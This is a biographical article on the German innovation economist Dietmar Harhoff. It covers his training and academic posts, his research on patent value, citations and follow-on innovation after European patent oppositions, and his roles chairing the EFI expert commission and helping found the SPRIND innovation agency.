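# Dietmar Harhoff: innovation economist and adviser on German research and AI policy

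## From mechanical engineering to the Max Planck Society

Dietmar Harhoff (born in Ahlen, Westphalia, in 1958) is a German innovation economist. He studies how inventors and companies produce new technologies, how patents help or hinder them, and how start-ups find money and people. He trained first as a mechanical engineer. Since 2013 he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, and from 2007 to 2019 he chaired the Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation, which advises the German federal government.

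The commission, known by its German initials EFI, is an independent body that publishes a report every year. In *Commission of Experts*, EFI describes its key task as analysing the strengths and weaknesses of the German innovation system, compared with other countries and with earlier years. It also makes proposals for national policy. The commission has continued without Harhoff, and Irene Bertschek, of the Mannheim research centre where he began his career as an economist, chaired it for its *Gutachten 2026* (2026).

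Harhoff's career has also involved the Max Planck Society, a publicly funded German organisation that runs research institutes, each under its own directors. He chaired the commission that prepared the founding of SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds ideas that could create new markets or technologies. He has sat on SPRIND's supervisory board since September 2020.

His advice has counted partly because of where he gave it. EFI's reports go to the Chancellor, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dietmar Harhoff, Ph.D*. He had been on the economics ministry's scientific advisory board for almost three years when he took the EFI chair, and from 2010 to 2021 he took part in Angela Merkel's Innovation Dialogue, where she discussed innovation with outside experts. More recently he has joined bodies that advise on artificial intelligence. This access doesn't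 guarantee influence, since a government can receive a report every year and do little with it. But few German economists have been able to advise the government on research policy so regularly, and he already had a scholarly reputation that he had earned independently of it.

### Dortmund, Harvard, MIT and Mannheim

Harhoff studied mechanical engineering at the University of Dortmund from 1980 to 1984, specialising in production engineering. He received a scholarship from the Studienstiftung, a German foundation that supports gifted students. In the Schumpeter School Stiftung's *Laudatio Prof. Dietmar Harhoff*, a speech given in his honour at a prize ceremony in 2013, a colleague joked that Harhoff had begun with "something proper" instead of economics.

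The most detailed record of Harhoff's posts is his CV, *Prof. Dietmar Harhoff, Ph.D*, on the website of his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. It lists only thirteen months of work in engineering. He was a visiting scientist in mechanical engineering at the University of Birmingham from March to September 1984, and worked at a Fraunhofer institute for production systems in Berlin from January to June 1985. (The Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, much of it for industry.) His engineering training later mattered to the people who elected him to academies.

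In 1985 he went to Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government on a McCloy scholarship, and he left in 1987 with a Master of Public Administration. The speaker in 2013 said this was perhaps not yet a clear turn to economics, but that Harhoff's interests were visibly moving that way.

The turn came at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he spent the next four years at the Sloan School of Management and received his PhD in 1991. His thesis, in the summary of the Innovation Growth Lab's *Dietmar Harhoff*, dealt with research incentives and voluntary information disclosure, in other words with why a company might give away what it has learned. The school gave the thesis its dissertation award. MIT also gave him much of his grounding in econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data, and the 2013 speech credits that grounding with taking him to the front of his field.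 (The speaker had once faced Harhoff's detailed questions on method as a young presenter at a conference, and remembered them.)

Back in Germany, Harhoff joined the Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) in Mannheim in May 1991. He worked first on industrial economics, the study of how firms compete and how markets are organised. After nine months as a visiting scholar at MIT in 1993, he moved to the University of Mannheim as assistant to the economist Konrad Stahl. In March 1995 he returned to ZEW as deputy scientific director and head of its research on company taxation and public finance. The Max Planck Society's shorter profile lists him at ZEW from 1991 to 1998 and omits the university post.

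Harhoff completed his habilitation, the traditional German qualification for a professorship, at the University of Mannheim in 1996. A habilitation requires a second major piece of research after the doctorate, and Harhoff wrote his on innovation in German manufacturing firms. Mannheim gave him the right to teach economics. He then spent a year as a research professor at the WZB, a social science centre in Berlin, while keeping his position at ZEW.

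By forty he had passed through an engineering faculty, a school of government, a management school and an economics department. German universities normally treat economics and business administration as separate disciplines with their own professorships, and most scholars stay in one. Harhoff qualified in economics but took his first chair in business.

### Professor in Munich, 1998 to 2013

That chair was in the faculty of business administration at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. He held it from December 1998 and, along with it, directed INNO-tec, the university's Institute for Innovation Research, Technology Management and Entrepreneurship. He turned down offers from Maastricht, ETH Zurich and Mannheim.

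He stayed active in both disciplines. He chaired the industrial economics committee of the Verein für Socialpolitik, the association of German-speaking economists, from 2005 to 2007, and was the association's vice president from 2009 to 2012. From 2007 to 2009 he chaired the commission on technology and innovation management in the business professors' association.

He was dean of LMU's business faculty from October 2005 to September 2007, and then its research dean for four years. In 2006 he coordinated a proposal for a "cluster of excellence" on innovation, a large research grouping for which universities compete nationally. The proposal reached the second round.

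Because of the Mannheim offer, which also came in 2006, LMU released Harhoff from all teaching from October 2007 to September 2011 so that he could lead a research project on innovation and incentives. In the Schumpeter School Stiftung speech, the speaker pointed out that Harhoff had eight semesters in a row free of teaching, while an ordinary professor is glad of one after eight. The release overlapped with his first years as EFI chair, and it is hard to see how he could have carried a full teaching load as well.

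In December 2007 he became director of the LMU Entrepreneurship Center, a post he kept until the end of 2019, well after he had given up the chair. He studied start-ups and also had some practical experience with them. He sat on the board of the Siemens Technology Accelerator from 2000 to 2004. In 2010 he co-founded the German Accelerator, at first called the German Silicon Valley Accelerator, and he chaired its board. In 2013 he co-founded the company octimine technologies, which he serves as scientific adviser.

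He kept his ties to the United States through these years. He was a visiting professor at MIT's Sloan School from March to September 2001 and at Stanford from January to October 2010, where he divided his time between the economics department and the university's institute for economic policy research. He returned to MIT for six months in 2017 and 2018.

### An economics department in a law institute

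On 1 March 2013 Harhoff became a director at what was then the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law. It was a legal research institute. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Institute*, it began in 1966 as an institute for foreign and international patent, copyright and competition law. Its directors when Harhoff arrived were two legal scholars, Josef Drexl and Reto Hilty.

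Max Planck Law, the network of the Society's legal institutes, gives two reasons for bringing economists into a law institute. The first is that economics provides tools for measuring what legal rules do in practice. A lawyer can explain exactly what a patent forbids, for instance, but finding out whether it slows down other inventors takes data and statistics. The second is that economists can build more realistic models of markets and institutions if they know the law that governs them. The institute also wanted to meet a growing demand for evidence-based policy advice. The economists brought methods new to a law institute, including a laboratory for experiments on why people innovate and what makes them creative.

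The new unit was first called the Munich Center for Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's announcement, *Dietmar Harhoff appointed Director of the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property* (2013), listed six fields of research: intellectual property rights, government policy on science, how companies manage new ideas, the founding of firms, the influence of culture and institutions, and why people invent.

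Much of this was already familiar to him. The institute expected the department to continue INNO-tec's research subjects within a broader framework, so his research questions changed less than his workplace did.

Harhoff founded this department but not the institute, which was already 47 years old. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *The Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law in Munich*, which explains the institute's change of name, says that he founded the department, and the institute's own history says that the department started under his direction. The two claims are easy to confuse because the institute took its present name on account of his department, whose work on innovation the old name did not cover.

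Sources differ on the year of the renaming. The institute's history gives 2013, but according to the announcement, the new name applied from January 2014. The announcement is the better guide to when the name took effect, and the history may give 2013 because the decision was made that year.

To take up the appointment, Harhoff gave up his civil servant status, which German professors usually hold for life. He stayed on at LMU as honorary professor for entrepreneurship and innovation, and since June 2014 he has headed a research centre there on the same subjects. The 2013 prize speaker called a Max Planck directorship the highest position in the profession, except perhaps that of economics minister.

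One of the directors also serves as managing director. Harhoff held the post in 2015 and 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023, and began a third term in January 2026.

### Honours and academy memberships

Harhoff's next major research prize after the Sloan dissertation award of 1991 was the University of Wuppertal's Schumpeter School Award, which he received in 2013. The award goes to an internationally known economist every two years and carries €10,000, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Prof. Dietmar Harhoff Receives Schumpeter School Award for Corporate and Economic Analysis* (2013). Harhoff was its second winner, after the American economist David Audretsch. According to the University of Wuppertal's *2013 Award Winner*, the jury chose him for his research on patents, on companies that reveal their inventions freely, and on venture capital. His venture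 capital studies examined how investors judge the teams behind start-ups and how a patent application can help a young company convince investors. The university also praised him for combining management research with economics, the two disciplines he had moved between since Mannheim.

In 2005 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* ranked Harhoff among the ten best economists in Germany by publications, and in 2013 it ranked him 44th by lifetime output. The speaker at the ceremony mentioned these rankings but distrusted them, because articles count in them even if hardly anyone cites them, and preferred to point to Harhoff's effect on politics and practice. A prize speech is bound to be generous, but the rankings are some independent evidence of his standing.

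Three German academies have elected Harhoff. The first was acatech, the academy of science and engineering, in 2008. The Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, followed in 2009. Its register of new members, *Neugewaehlte Mitglieder 2009*, dates his admission to the section for economics and empirical social sciences to 9 December 2009. The Leopoldina's *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dietmar Harhoff Ph.D* also gives 2009, but his CV from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition gives 2010.

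The third was the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, which elects members for their scholarly work and accepts no applications. When it announced his election, the academy attributed his international reputation to his work on patents (Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften, 2015). Arnold Picot had introduced him to the members on behalf of the academy's section, thirty years after Harhoff earned his Dortmund diploma, and had emphasized his technical knowledge instead. Picot said this knowledge allowed Harhoff to build bridges to the natural sciences and engineering, which made him especially valuable to an academy that includes all these fields (Picot, 2014, *Vorstellung der neuen Mitglieder der Sektion II*).

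President Frank-Walter Steinmeier awarded Harhoff the Federal Cross of Merit, First Class, on 2 September 2019, a few months after Harhoff had left the EFI chair. Harhoff received it that December in Berlin at the research ministry, which had proposed him for the honour. The award recognised his long service in giving the federal government independent scientific advice on research and innovation, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Dietmar Harhoff is Awarded the Federal Cross of Merit 1. Class* (2019). The honour is good evidence that the government valued Harhoff as an adviser, but weaker evidence that it followed his advice.

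## Research on patents and the sharing of knowledge

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the owner has to publish how the invention works. Patent offices keep complete records, so economists can easily count how many patents a company or a country holds. But a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth very little, so the count is a poor measure of innovation. Harhoff began working on this problem in the 1990s, and he later used some of the same measures to study whether patents hinder other inventors.

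### What a patent is worth

An invented example shows how counting patents can mislead. Company A owns ten patents. Nine are worth €10,000 each, and the tenth, on a successful drug, is worth €5 million. Company B owns twenty patents worth €20,000 each. Judged by the number of patents, B is twice as innovative as A. But A's patents are worth €5.09 million in total, almost thirteen times as much as B's €400,000.

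Real patents are about as uneven. Gambardella, Harhoff and Verspagen (2008), in *The Value of European Patents*, used a large European survey to estimate a mean value of more than €3 million. The median was about a tenth of that, and the most common value was only a few thousand euros. Renewal fees point the same way. Owners have to keep paying to keep a patent in force, so each payment is a sign that the patent is still worth more than the fee. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reproduces estimates of this kind that the economist Ariel Pakes published in 1986. In those figures, the top tenth of patents held about 47 percent of the total value in Germany, 56 percent in the United Kingdom and 69 percent in France. (The German data covered only granted patents and the other two covered all applications, which may explain part of the gap.)

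Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, tested which of three mathematical curves best describes this unevenness. The log-normal distribution fitted their data best, so the logarithms of the values roughly follow a bell curve. If those logarithms have mean μ and variance σ², the mean value is e^(μ+σ²/2), the median is e^μ and the most common value is e^(μ−σ²). A mean ten times the median therefore implies a median a hundred times the most common value. The figures from the later European survey fit that pattern closely.

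Researchers needed a sign of value that they could read from public records. The obvious candidate was the patent citation, a reference from a later patent to an earlier one. In the invented example, if later patents cite the drug patent forty times and every other patent once, A leads B by 49 citations to 20. To test whether more valuable patents really are cited more often, Harhoff and his co-authors asked patent owners what their patents were worth.

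In *Citation Frequency and the Value of Patented Inventions*, Harhoff, Narin and colleagues (1999) collected owners' estimates of the value of 964 inventions made in the United States and Germany. The owners had all paid German renewal fees until the patents reached full term in 1995. These fees rise steeply with a patent's age, so few owners keep paying that long without a good reason. The researchers counted the later US and German patents that cited each of these patents. Full-term patents had significantly more citations than patents that owners had let lapse. Among the full-term patents, citations rose with the value that the owners reported.

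In the 1997 working-paper version, which used 962 inventions, Harhoff and colleagues also estimated that among the most cited patents, a single US citation implied more than $1 million of value on average. They reported "considerable noise" in the relationship between citations and value. Citations therefore help to compare large groups of patents, but multiplying one patent's citations by $1 million would not reliably give its value. The owners were also judging inventions from the 1970s, and they estimated only what the inventions were worth to themselves, leaving out any gains to customers and competitors.

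In *Citations, Family Size, Opposition and the Value of Patent Rights*, Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (2003) compared owners' estimates of their patents' value with a wider set of indicators. Value again rose with the number of citations a patent received, and also with the number of earlier patents it cited. References to scientific articles and other non-patent literature helped predict the value of pharmaceutical and chemical patents, but not of patents in other fields. Patents were particularly valuable if their owners had sought protection in many countries, or if they had survived an opposition, the procedure in which third parties ask the patent office to revoke or narrow a new patent.

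Both signs involve money, since an owner pays extra fees for every additional country and a rival has little reason to pay for an attack on a patent that doesn't matter. Even so, Gambardella and his co-authors found that citations alone explained as much of a patent's value as its references, its claims (the separate points the owner wants protected) and its number of countries combined.

Scherer and Harhoff drew the policy conclusion in *Technology policy for a world of skew-distributed outcomes* (2000). If a few projects produce most of the returns, a government has to support many to have a good chance of a big success. It should judge the programme by those few successes and accept that most projects will fail. The argument follows from the numbers, but it also gives anyone running a programme without results a convenient defence, because they can say that a big success may still come.

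### Do patents block later inventors?

Some economists argue that patents cut other inventors off from knowledge they need. Others reply that companies would spend less on research without the prospect of a patent. In *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues (2025) studied whether patents block later inventions. An inventor who wants to build on a patented technology needs freedom to operate, the ability to use the technology without infringing someone's rights. Usually that means a licence from the owner. Without one, the inventor can't legally use the technology while the patent is in force.

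Oppositions at the European Patent Office (EPO) provide many cases of invalidated patents. Anyone can file an opposition within nine months of the grant, and the decision applies in every country that the patent covers. *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate* (Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg, 2019), an early version of the study, put the historical opposition rate at about 6 percent of patents. Fewer than 10 percent of oppositions end without a ruling, whereas more than 90 percent of US patent lawsuits end in a settlement. However, the opposed patents are not a random sample. In an earlier study of biotechnology and pharmaceutical patents, Harhoff and Markus Reitzig found that 8.6 percent had been opposed, and that valuable patents were opposed more often.

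Comparing invalidated patents with surviving ones would be misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. The invalidated patents had more claims, for example, and more early citations. The researchers needed a factor that affected the decision but was otherwise unrelated to the invention. They used whether the examiner who granted the patent also sat on the panel that heard the opposition. EPO officials told them that this depends on whether other examiners with the right expertise are available, which makes it partly a matter of chance. When the original examiner sits on the panel, the patent is about five percentage points less likely to be invalidated, presumably because few people like to overturn their own decisions.

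The method fails if examiners tend to be assigned to particular kinds of cases. Gaessler and colleagues' online appendix (2023) contains many checks for this. Patents with and without the original examiner on the panel were alike on ten of eleven characteristics and differed only slightly on the other. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until the decision and diverged afterwards. The method is still limited because the original examiner's presence affects the outcome only in close cases. The researchers estimate that these make up 6 to 20 percent of the patents, although they resemble the rest of the sample.

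The final sample contained 38,405 opposed patents. An ordinary regression showed no effect of invalidation on citations by other companies over the next five years. The estimate using the staffing lottery was 0.148 on a logarithmic scale, or about 16 percent more citations. One plausible reason for the difference is that owners defend their patents hardest in promising technologies, so many of the invalidated patents are in fields other companies are already leaving.

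The 16 percent estimate is imprecise. With standard errors grouped by technology class, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 32 percent. The base is also small, since the average patent in the sample received only 0.8 such citations in five years. When the researchers used the number of citations instead of its logarithm, they estimated about 0.29 additional citations per patent, and zero was within the margin of error.

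### Why the effect is U-shaped

Individual cases differ from the average in a pattern that the researchers had predicted from a model of licensing. In a hypothetical case, negotiating a licence costs €50,000. If the invention would earn a licensee only €20,000, nobody negotiates, and the patent blocks a small improvement to which no one would have objected. If it would earn €500,000, both sides can profit from a licence, so they sign one. Invalidating the patent then changes little, because other companies could already use the invention.

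The owner of a very valuable invention has a different reason to refuse a license. A licensed competitor would push down prices and take customers, which economists call rent dissipation, and the fee might not make up for the loss. Invalidation should therefore free up the most follow-on innovation when an invention's value is very low or very high, and the least when it is in between, which gives the U-shape.

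To test this, the researchers divided the patents into four groups by value, using an index of claims, technology classes and number of countries. They also accounted for patent thickets, areas where many companies hold overlapping patents and can block one another. Removing one patent in a thicket doesn't free anyone to use the technology, because the other patents still block them. In *How to measure patent thickets* (2011), Harhoff and two co-authors had proposed a way to measure these thickets.

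| Value of the original invention | Change in citations after invalidation | Change where there is no thicket |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +25% (not significant) | +67% |
| Second quarter | −13% (not significant) | +21% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +8% (not significant) | +66% |
| Highest quarter | +38% | +134% |

The evidence for the right-hand side of the U is fairly strong, since the highest quarter differs clearly from the second quarter in both columns. The evidence for the left-hand side is weaker. The lowest quarter differs from the second only at the lenient 10 percent level in the first column, and not significantly in the other. The kinds of follow-on innovation still fit the theory. Invalidating low-value patents led mostly to additional low-value inventions outside the owner's market, while invalidating high-value patents led mainly to valuable inventions by companies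 in the owner's own market.

In another check in the appendix, the researchers left out citations by the opponent. The estimate for the highest quarter fell by about half and was no longer significant, although it stayed large and significant where there was no thicket. Much of the new work after a valuable patent is invalidated therefore seems to come from the company that opposed it. This would be expected if the owner had been keeping a rival out, but it also means that the benefit may not spread very far.

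An earlier American study by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a much larger effect, with citations rising by 50 percent on average after a US appeals court invalidated a patent. According to IPdigIT's *Do patent rights facilitate or impede cumulative innovation?* (2014), the rise was significant only in complex technologies such as computers, electronics and medical instruments, where one product may involve many patents. In 2019 Gaessler and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Europe, with the strongest effects in fields such as chemistry and for small and medium-sized patent owners. They attributed the difference to the American sample, because only very valuable patents reach the appeals court and many of the drug cases there come from makers of generic medicines who want to sell an existing drug, not invent a new one. This explanation is reasonable, and the European sample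 is also more than ten times as large.

On its page about the project, the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition suggests that policy may not face an impossible choice between encouraging breakthroughs and letting others build on them. The study supports this only in part, because it measures what happened after companies had already made and patented their inventions. Opposition cases can't show how many of those inventions companies would have made under weaker patents.

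### Can citations be trusted?

Nearly all of this research depends on citations, and critics object that many citations have little to do with the spread of knowledge. An applicant may cite a patent for legal or strategic reasons, or cite one that is barely relevant. The surveys of patent owners were one answer, because they tested citations against an independent estimate of value. But they can't show that the later invention built on the one cited.

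The opposition study relied partly on how the EPO handles citations. The office's trained staff produce or check them, so European patents contain fewer but more relevant citations than American ones. The researchers also repeated their main estimate with other citation measures. The effect remained when they counted only citations by examiners. It was smaller, and not statistically significant, when they counted only the citations most relevant to whether an invention is new, or when they counted citations in US patents.

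The most useful check compared the text of patents instead of counting citations. After an invalidation, the researchers found about 8 percent more later patents whose text closely resembled that of the opposed patent. This effect is smaller than the 16 percent, but the critics' objection doesn't apply to it. Harhoff also co-founded octimine, a patent-search company.

### Losing a collaborator

Patents make knowledge public, but inventors also learn from the people they work with. This learning is hard to measure from what happens after someone leaves, because people usually leave for a reason. If someone quits a failing team, for instance, the team's later results would have been poor anyway. Felix Poege, Harhoff and three co-authors avoided this problem in *Filling the Gap* (2026) by studying 845 unexpected deaths of active inventors in corporate research. They followed the inventors who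 had worked with the deceased and compared those from the same organisation with those from outside it.

Inventors who lost an outside collaborator became substantially less productive, especially if that person had probably been important to their work. Losing a colleague in their own organisation had virtually no effect. The researchers attribute this to the employer, which can keep the work going if it manages its knowledge well and can hire a replacement, whereas no one is responsible for replacing a collaborator at another company.

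The estimate covers only the survivors' output, and the company still loses whatever the dead inventor would have produced. The near-zero effect is also an average over many employers and depends on how well they make up for the loss, so it doesn't show that colleagues are unimportant.

### Why innovators give knowledge away

Companies also share knowledge that they could keep to themselves. Harhoff first studied this in his MIT thesis. A company can have good business reasons to share the results of research it paid for. For example, a chemical company that publishes a better way to use its product may sell more of it.

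More than thirty years after his thesis, Harhoff returned to the subject with Jason Potts, Andrew Torrance and Eric von Hippel in *Profiting from Data Commons* (2024). They define data commons as freely accessible repositories of data, information and knowledge that are useful for innovation. With these repositories, innovators can spend less on gathering information before starting on the next advance, and they don't have to negotiate for access. The second benefit is relevant to the opposition study, where the cost of negotiating was the likely reason low-value patents blocked small improvements.

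The paper draws on theory and existing evidence about commons. It mainly argues that people who develop such information at their own expense surprisingly often have an economic incentive to give it away. The four authors also found important exceptions, which matter for policy because a government can leave sharing to companies only where they profit from it. The authors call for more research on how to design data commons and for policies that would make these commons more useful.

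## Advising the federal government on research and innovation

Harhoff chaired EFI from March 2007 to April 2019 and exerted much of his influence on German policy through it. Uwe Cantner, an economist at the University of Jena who had joined the commission in 2015, succeeded him in June 2019 and led it until the summer of 2025, according to EFI (2025).

### How EFI works

The federal government set up the commission by a resolution of August 2006, and the rules in EFI's *Law on appointment* still reflect it. EFI has up to six members, all internationally recognized scholars of innovation. The research ministry appoints them for four years with the agreement of the whole government, and can reappoint them. Members may not sit in a government or parliament or represent a business association or trade union. They elect their own chair by secret ballot.

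The government also pays for EFI, which is an obvious weak point in a body that assesses government policy. The rules offer some protection, because EFI is bound only by its mandate, must publish its opinions, and lets members who disagree with the majority say so in the report. EFI criticised the government openly. In 2019, for example, it objected that politicians had raised the number of university research clusters to 57, above the agreed 45 to 50, without adding money.

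Each report comments on current policy and then examines a few main topics, which in 2019 included start-ups, the energy transition and blockchain. Outside researchers contribute background studies, and the commission's Berlin office and the members' assistants also help. For the 2018 report, the members also interviewed people in Silicon Valley. The ministries concerned may comment during the drafting and attend meetings, which helps catch errors but also lets them argue against criticism before the public sees it.

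The EFI reports are collective work, so a recommendation from these years is not simply Harhoff's own opinion. All six members signed the forewords in 2018 and 2019, and they divided up the public presentation. In 2019 Christoph Böhringer explained the chapter on energy, Cantner explained the one on universities, and the deputy chair, Monika Schnitzer, defended the proposal on taxes. Harhoff spoke for the commission as a whole.

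The report formally goes to the research ministry, but in practice the members hand it to the Chancellor, and the government passes it on to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The government then replies in its own research report, as the research minister, Johanna Wanka, promised in 2018 (Pfalz (2018), in *Priorität für Digitalisierung*). The government has no duty to carry out the recommendations, and most of them need money or new laws, which require parliament's approval. EFI accepted this, and wrote in 2019 that decisions on innovation policy are ultimately a matter for elected representatives.

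### The verdicts of 2018 and 2019

EFI's *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2018) concluded that research policy had developed well in recent years. The federal budget was in surplus, but the parties were taking a long time to form a government, and the commission feared that they would waste a good opportunity. It wanted digital technology to have a much higher priority, since Germany was not competitive in fast broadband. According to EFI's *Freie Fahrt für mehr Innovationen!* (2018), Harhoff said that the country had to step on the gas.

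A year later the new government had announced many plans. In its *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2019), EFI welcomed them as a sign that research remained a priority and asked the government to act on them soon. It added that Germany was still far from consistently evaluating its research programmes on the basis of evidence. The newspaper *Handelsblatt* translated the verdict into a school grade of three to four at best, on a scale from one (very good) to six. Its article appears in the Max-Planck-Institut für Innovation und Wettbewerb's *Medienspiegel Übergabe des Jahresgutachtens 2019 der Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI)* (2019), a collection of press reports.

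EFI's doubts were partly about funding. In 2013 it had recommended that Germany spend 3.5 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development, and in September 2018 the government adopted this as its target for 2025. The coalition had set aside an additional €2 billion for 2018 to 2021, but EFI calculated that the federal share would cost about €3.3 billion even if the economy did not grow. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, the cost would almost double, because the target is a percentage of GDP. Germany spent 3 percent in 2017 and still only about 3.1 percent in 2023.

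In 2019, Harhoff gave the highest priority to the energy transition. EFI argued that many climate-friendly technologies were ready for the market but couldn't compete because emitting carbon dioxide cost too little. It proposed basing energy taxes on carbon content and using the extra revenue to support poorer households. The Social Democrats, one of the governing parties, already wanted a carbon tax, but the economics minister, Peter Altmaier, had rejected one. Later that year the government agreed on a carbon price for heating and motor fuels, which took effect in 2021. EFI had given supporters of a carbon price a good economic argument, but they already had a governing party on their side, so it is hard to say how much difference the argument made.

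Some of those EFI criticised thought it had been careless. The commission had found that publications from projects funded by the German Research Foundation, the country's main funder of university research, were of lower quality than those in comparable countries. The foundation replied that national research systems differ too much in structure and purpose for such a comparison. This is a fair objection to the ranking, but EFI had not claimed to know the causes and had asked for more research into them.

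### Tax support for company research

Governments can support company research by funding selected projects or by cutting taxes for every company that does research. In 2018 Germany still relied on project funding, unlike most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. EFI had been recommending tax support for years, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, which find it harder to finance research.

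EFI proposed a tax credit on the wages of research staff. At a rate of 25 percent, for example, a start-up that paid its researchers €400,000 would receive €100,000. Companies would deduct the credit from the wage tax they pay on behalf of their employees. Start-ups often make no profit at first, so they would not benefit from a cut in profit tax, but they could use this credit because they owe wage tax as soon as they hire people.

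EFI was far from alone in wanting this. Business associations had demanded it for years, and the previous coalition had promised it but failed to agree on the details. By early 2019 the argument was mostly about which companies should benefit:

| | Who would qualify | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EFI | Companies with up to 249 employees and less than €50 million in sales | No cap per company |
| Economics minister Peter Altmaier | Companies with up to 3,000 employees | Permanent |
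| Finance minister Olaf Scholz (draft law) | All companies | €500,000 a year per company, for four years |

Scholz's draft would have cost €1.25 billion a year. Companies could claim 25 percent of up to €2 million in research wages, for a maximum credit of €500,000. Schnitzer objected that large companies would take the money without doing more research. A company that already spends €100 million on research wages would collect the full €500,000 whether or not it started another project. The Greens, then in opposition, made much the same criticism. Industry wanted large companies included and the scheme made permanent.

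Harhoff said that every euro of lost tax revenue would lead on average to €1.33 in additional private research spending. Germany had no scheme of its own to check this figure against. The journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda wrote in a blog post that, with budgets tightening, he expected the €5 billion to be missing from direct funding for universities and research institutes. EFI's figure isn't evidence against this, because it measures the effect of tax support relative to no support, not relative to other ways of spending the same money.

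The law took effect on 1 January 2020. It covers companies of every size and no longer includes the four-year limit. EFI got the instrument it had asked for, but without the restriction it considered essential. In 2024 the government raised the rate for small and medium-sized companies to 35 percent, which fits EFI's argument, but it also raised the ceiling on eligible costs to €10 million, which benefits larger companies most.

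### The origins of SPRIND

Harhoff's part in the founding of SPRIND began outside EFI. In the spring of 2016 Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, told Merkel's Innovation Dialogue about two American agencies that fund seemingly crazy ideas. One of their competitions was for a driverless vehicle that could navigate 240 kilometres of desert. According to *Allez hopp!* (Wiarda, 2018), Stratmann and Harhoff convinced Merkel that Germany was good at improving existing technologies but poor at replacing them. A group of experts then drew up a paper on a German agency, with Stratmann as chair and Harhoff as editor.

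Harhoff told Wiarda that disruptive innovations displace existing products and wipe out the advantages of established companies. The examples included Uber, Airbnb and cloud computing, none of which came from Germany. German officials prefer the word *Sprunginnovation*, or "leap innovation", which means the same but sounds less destructive.

EFI endorsed the proposal in its 2018 report and credited the Innovation Dialogue with it. This endorsement carries less weight because EFI's chair had edited the original paper. The proposal also had outside support from the FDP-Fraktion (2018), the parliamentary group of the liberal party, which called for an agency with a civilian focus because the one in the coalition agreement mainly covered security and military technology.

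On 29 August 2018 the cabinet decided to found two agencies, a civilian one under the research and economics ministries and another for cybersecurity under the interior and defence ministries. EFI approved of the separation, which kept the civilian agency out of the long-running argument among German scientists over whether they should do military research.

### How the agency differs from ordinary funding

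The planners of SPRIND wanted the agency to start by hiring people, whereas in an ordinary programme a ministry announces a subject and reviewers choose among researchers' proposals. The agency would employ "innovation managers" for at most five or six years, and each applicant would have to present an idea for a technological breakthrough. These managers would choose the teams, decide how much money each received, and stop projects that weren't working. The government told the Bundestag that it had studied agencies in several countries before settling on this approach.

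The model was DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, founded in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Like DARPA, the German agency would have two main instruments. In a competition, several teams try different solutions to the same problem. A flagship project pays for research and development on one problem over three to five years and should end with a product on the market. According to *Eckpunkte der Agentur zur Förderung von Sprunginnovationen* (2018), the government's outline of the plan, an idea qualifies if its technology is radically new or if it could change a market.

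The government planned €151 million for 2019 to 2022, less than the roughly €215 million for the cybersecurity agency, and expected to need another €1 billion over ten years. DARPA had about $3 billion a year and 220 employees, nearly half of them programme managers, according to figures presented to the Bundestag. The comparison is a little unfair because DARPA serves the world's largest military, but EFI also thought the German budget too small. Simple probability supports EFI's view. If one project in ten succeeds, an agency with ten independent projects has a 65 percent chance of at least one success, and an agency with thirty has a 96 percent chance. In 2000, Scherer and Harhoff had made the same case for funding many risky projects.

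### From founding commission to Freedom Act

Harhoff chaired SPRIND's founding commission from March 2019, when he was in his last weeks as EFI chair. The software entrepreneur Rafael Laguna de la Vera became founding director, and the agency set up in Leipzig at the end of the year. Harhoff joined its supervisory board in September 2020. Because he helped to propose, endorse, found and oversee the agency, he knew its purpose well, but he isn't an independent judge of its success.

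SPRIND's planners had promised it unusual freedom. The agency is a limited company owned by the federal government, and Wiarda reported in 2018 that public-sector pay rules would not apply to it. EFI warned that it would disappoint expectations unless its daily work was independent of politicians. At first, SPRIND had less freedom than promised. Because it spent public money under federal budget law, ministries had to approve its important decisions, and rules against paying people more than comparable federal employees made recruitment harder. It also had little freedom to invest directly in the companies it supported.

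The SPRIND Freedom Act loosened these restrictions at the end of 2023. It gave the agency more room to set pay, choose how it finances projects and carry unspent money into later years. EFI names Cantner as one of those who pushed for the law, so EFI's contribution came mainly after Harhoff's time there.

### Critics and results

Klaus Diepold, a professor of data processing in Munich, demanded an end to what he called "money burning" before SPRIND opened. Critics like him argued that a state agency for producing disruptive innovations is a contradiction because nobody can plan them. Fraunhofer ISI (2019), an innovation research institute, agreed that such innovations can't be ordered or planned but drew a milder conclusion, asking for realistic expectations and reforms to the wider innovation system. SPRIND's competitions answer part of the objection because they set a problem and leave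 the solution open, but someone still has to choose the problem and may choose badly.

The Social Democrat Manja Schüle, more concerned with control, accepted that the agency needed freedom but insisted that parliament must be able to check how it spends public money. These aims conflict, because an innovation manager who must justify every decision to auditors will probably choose safer projects. Germany already had plenty of programmes for those.

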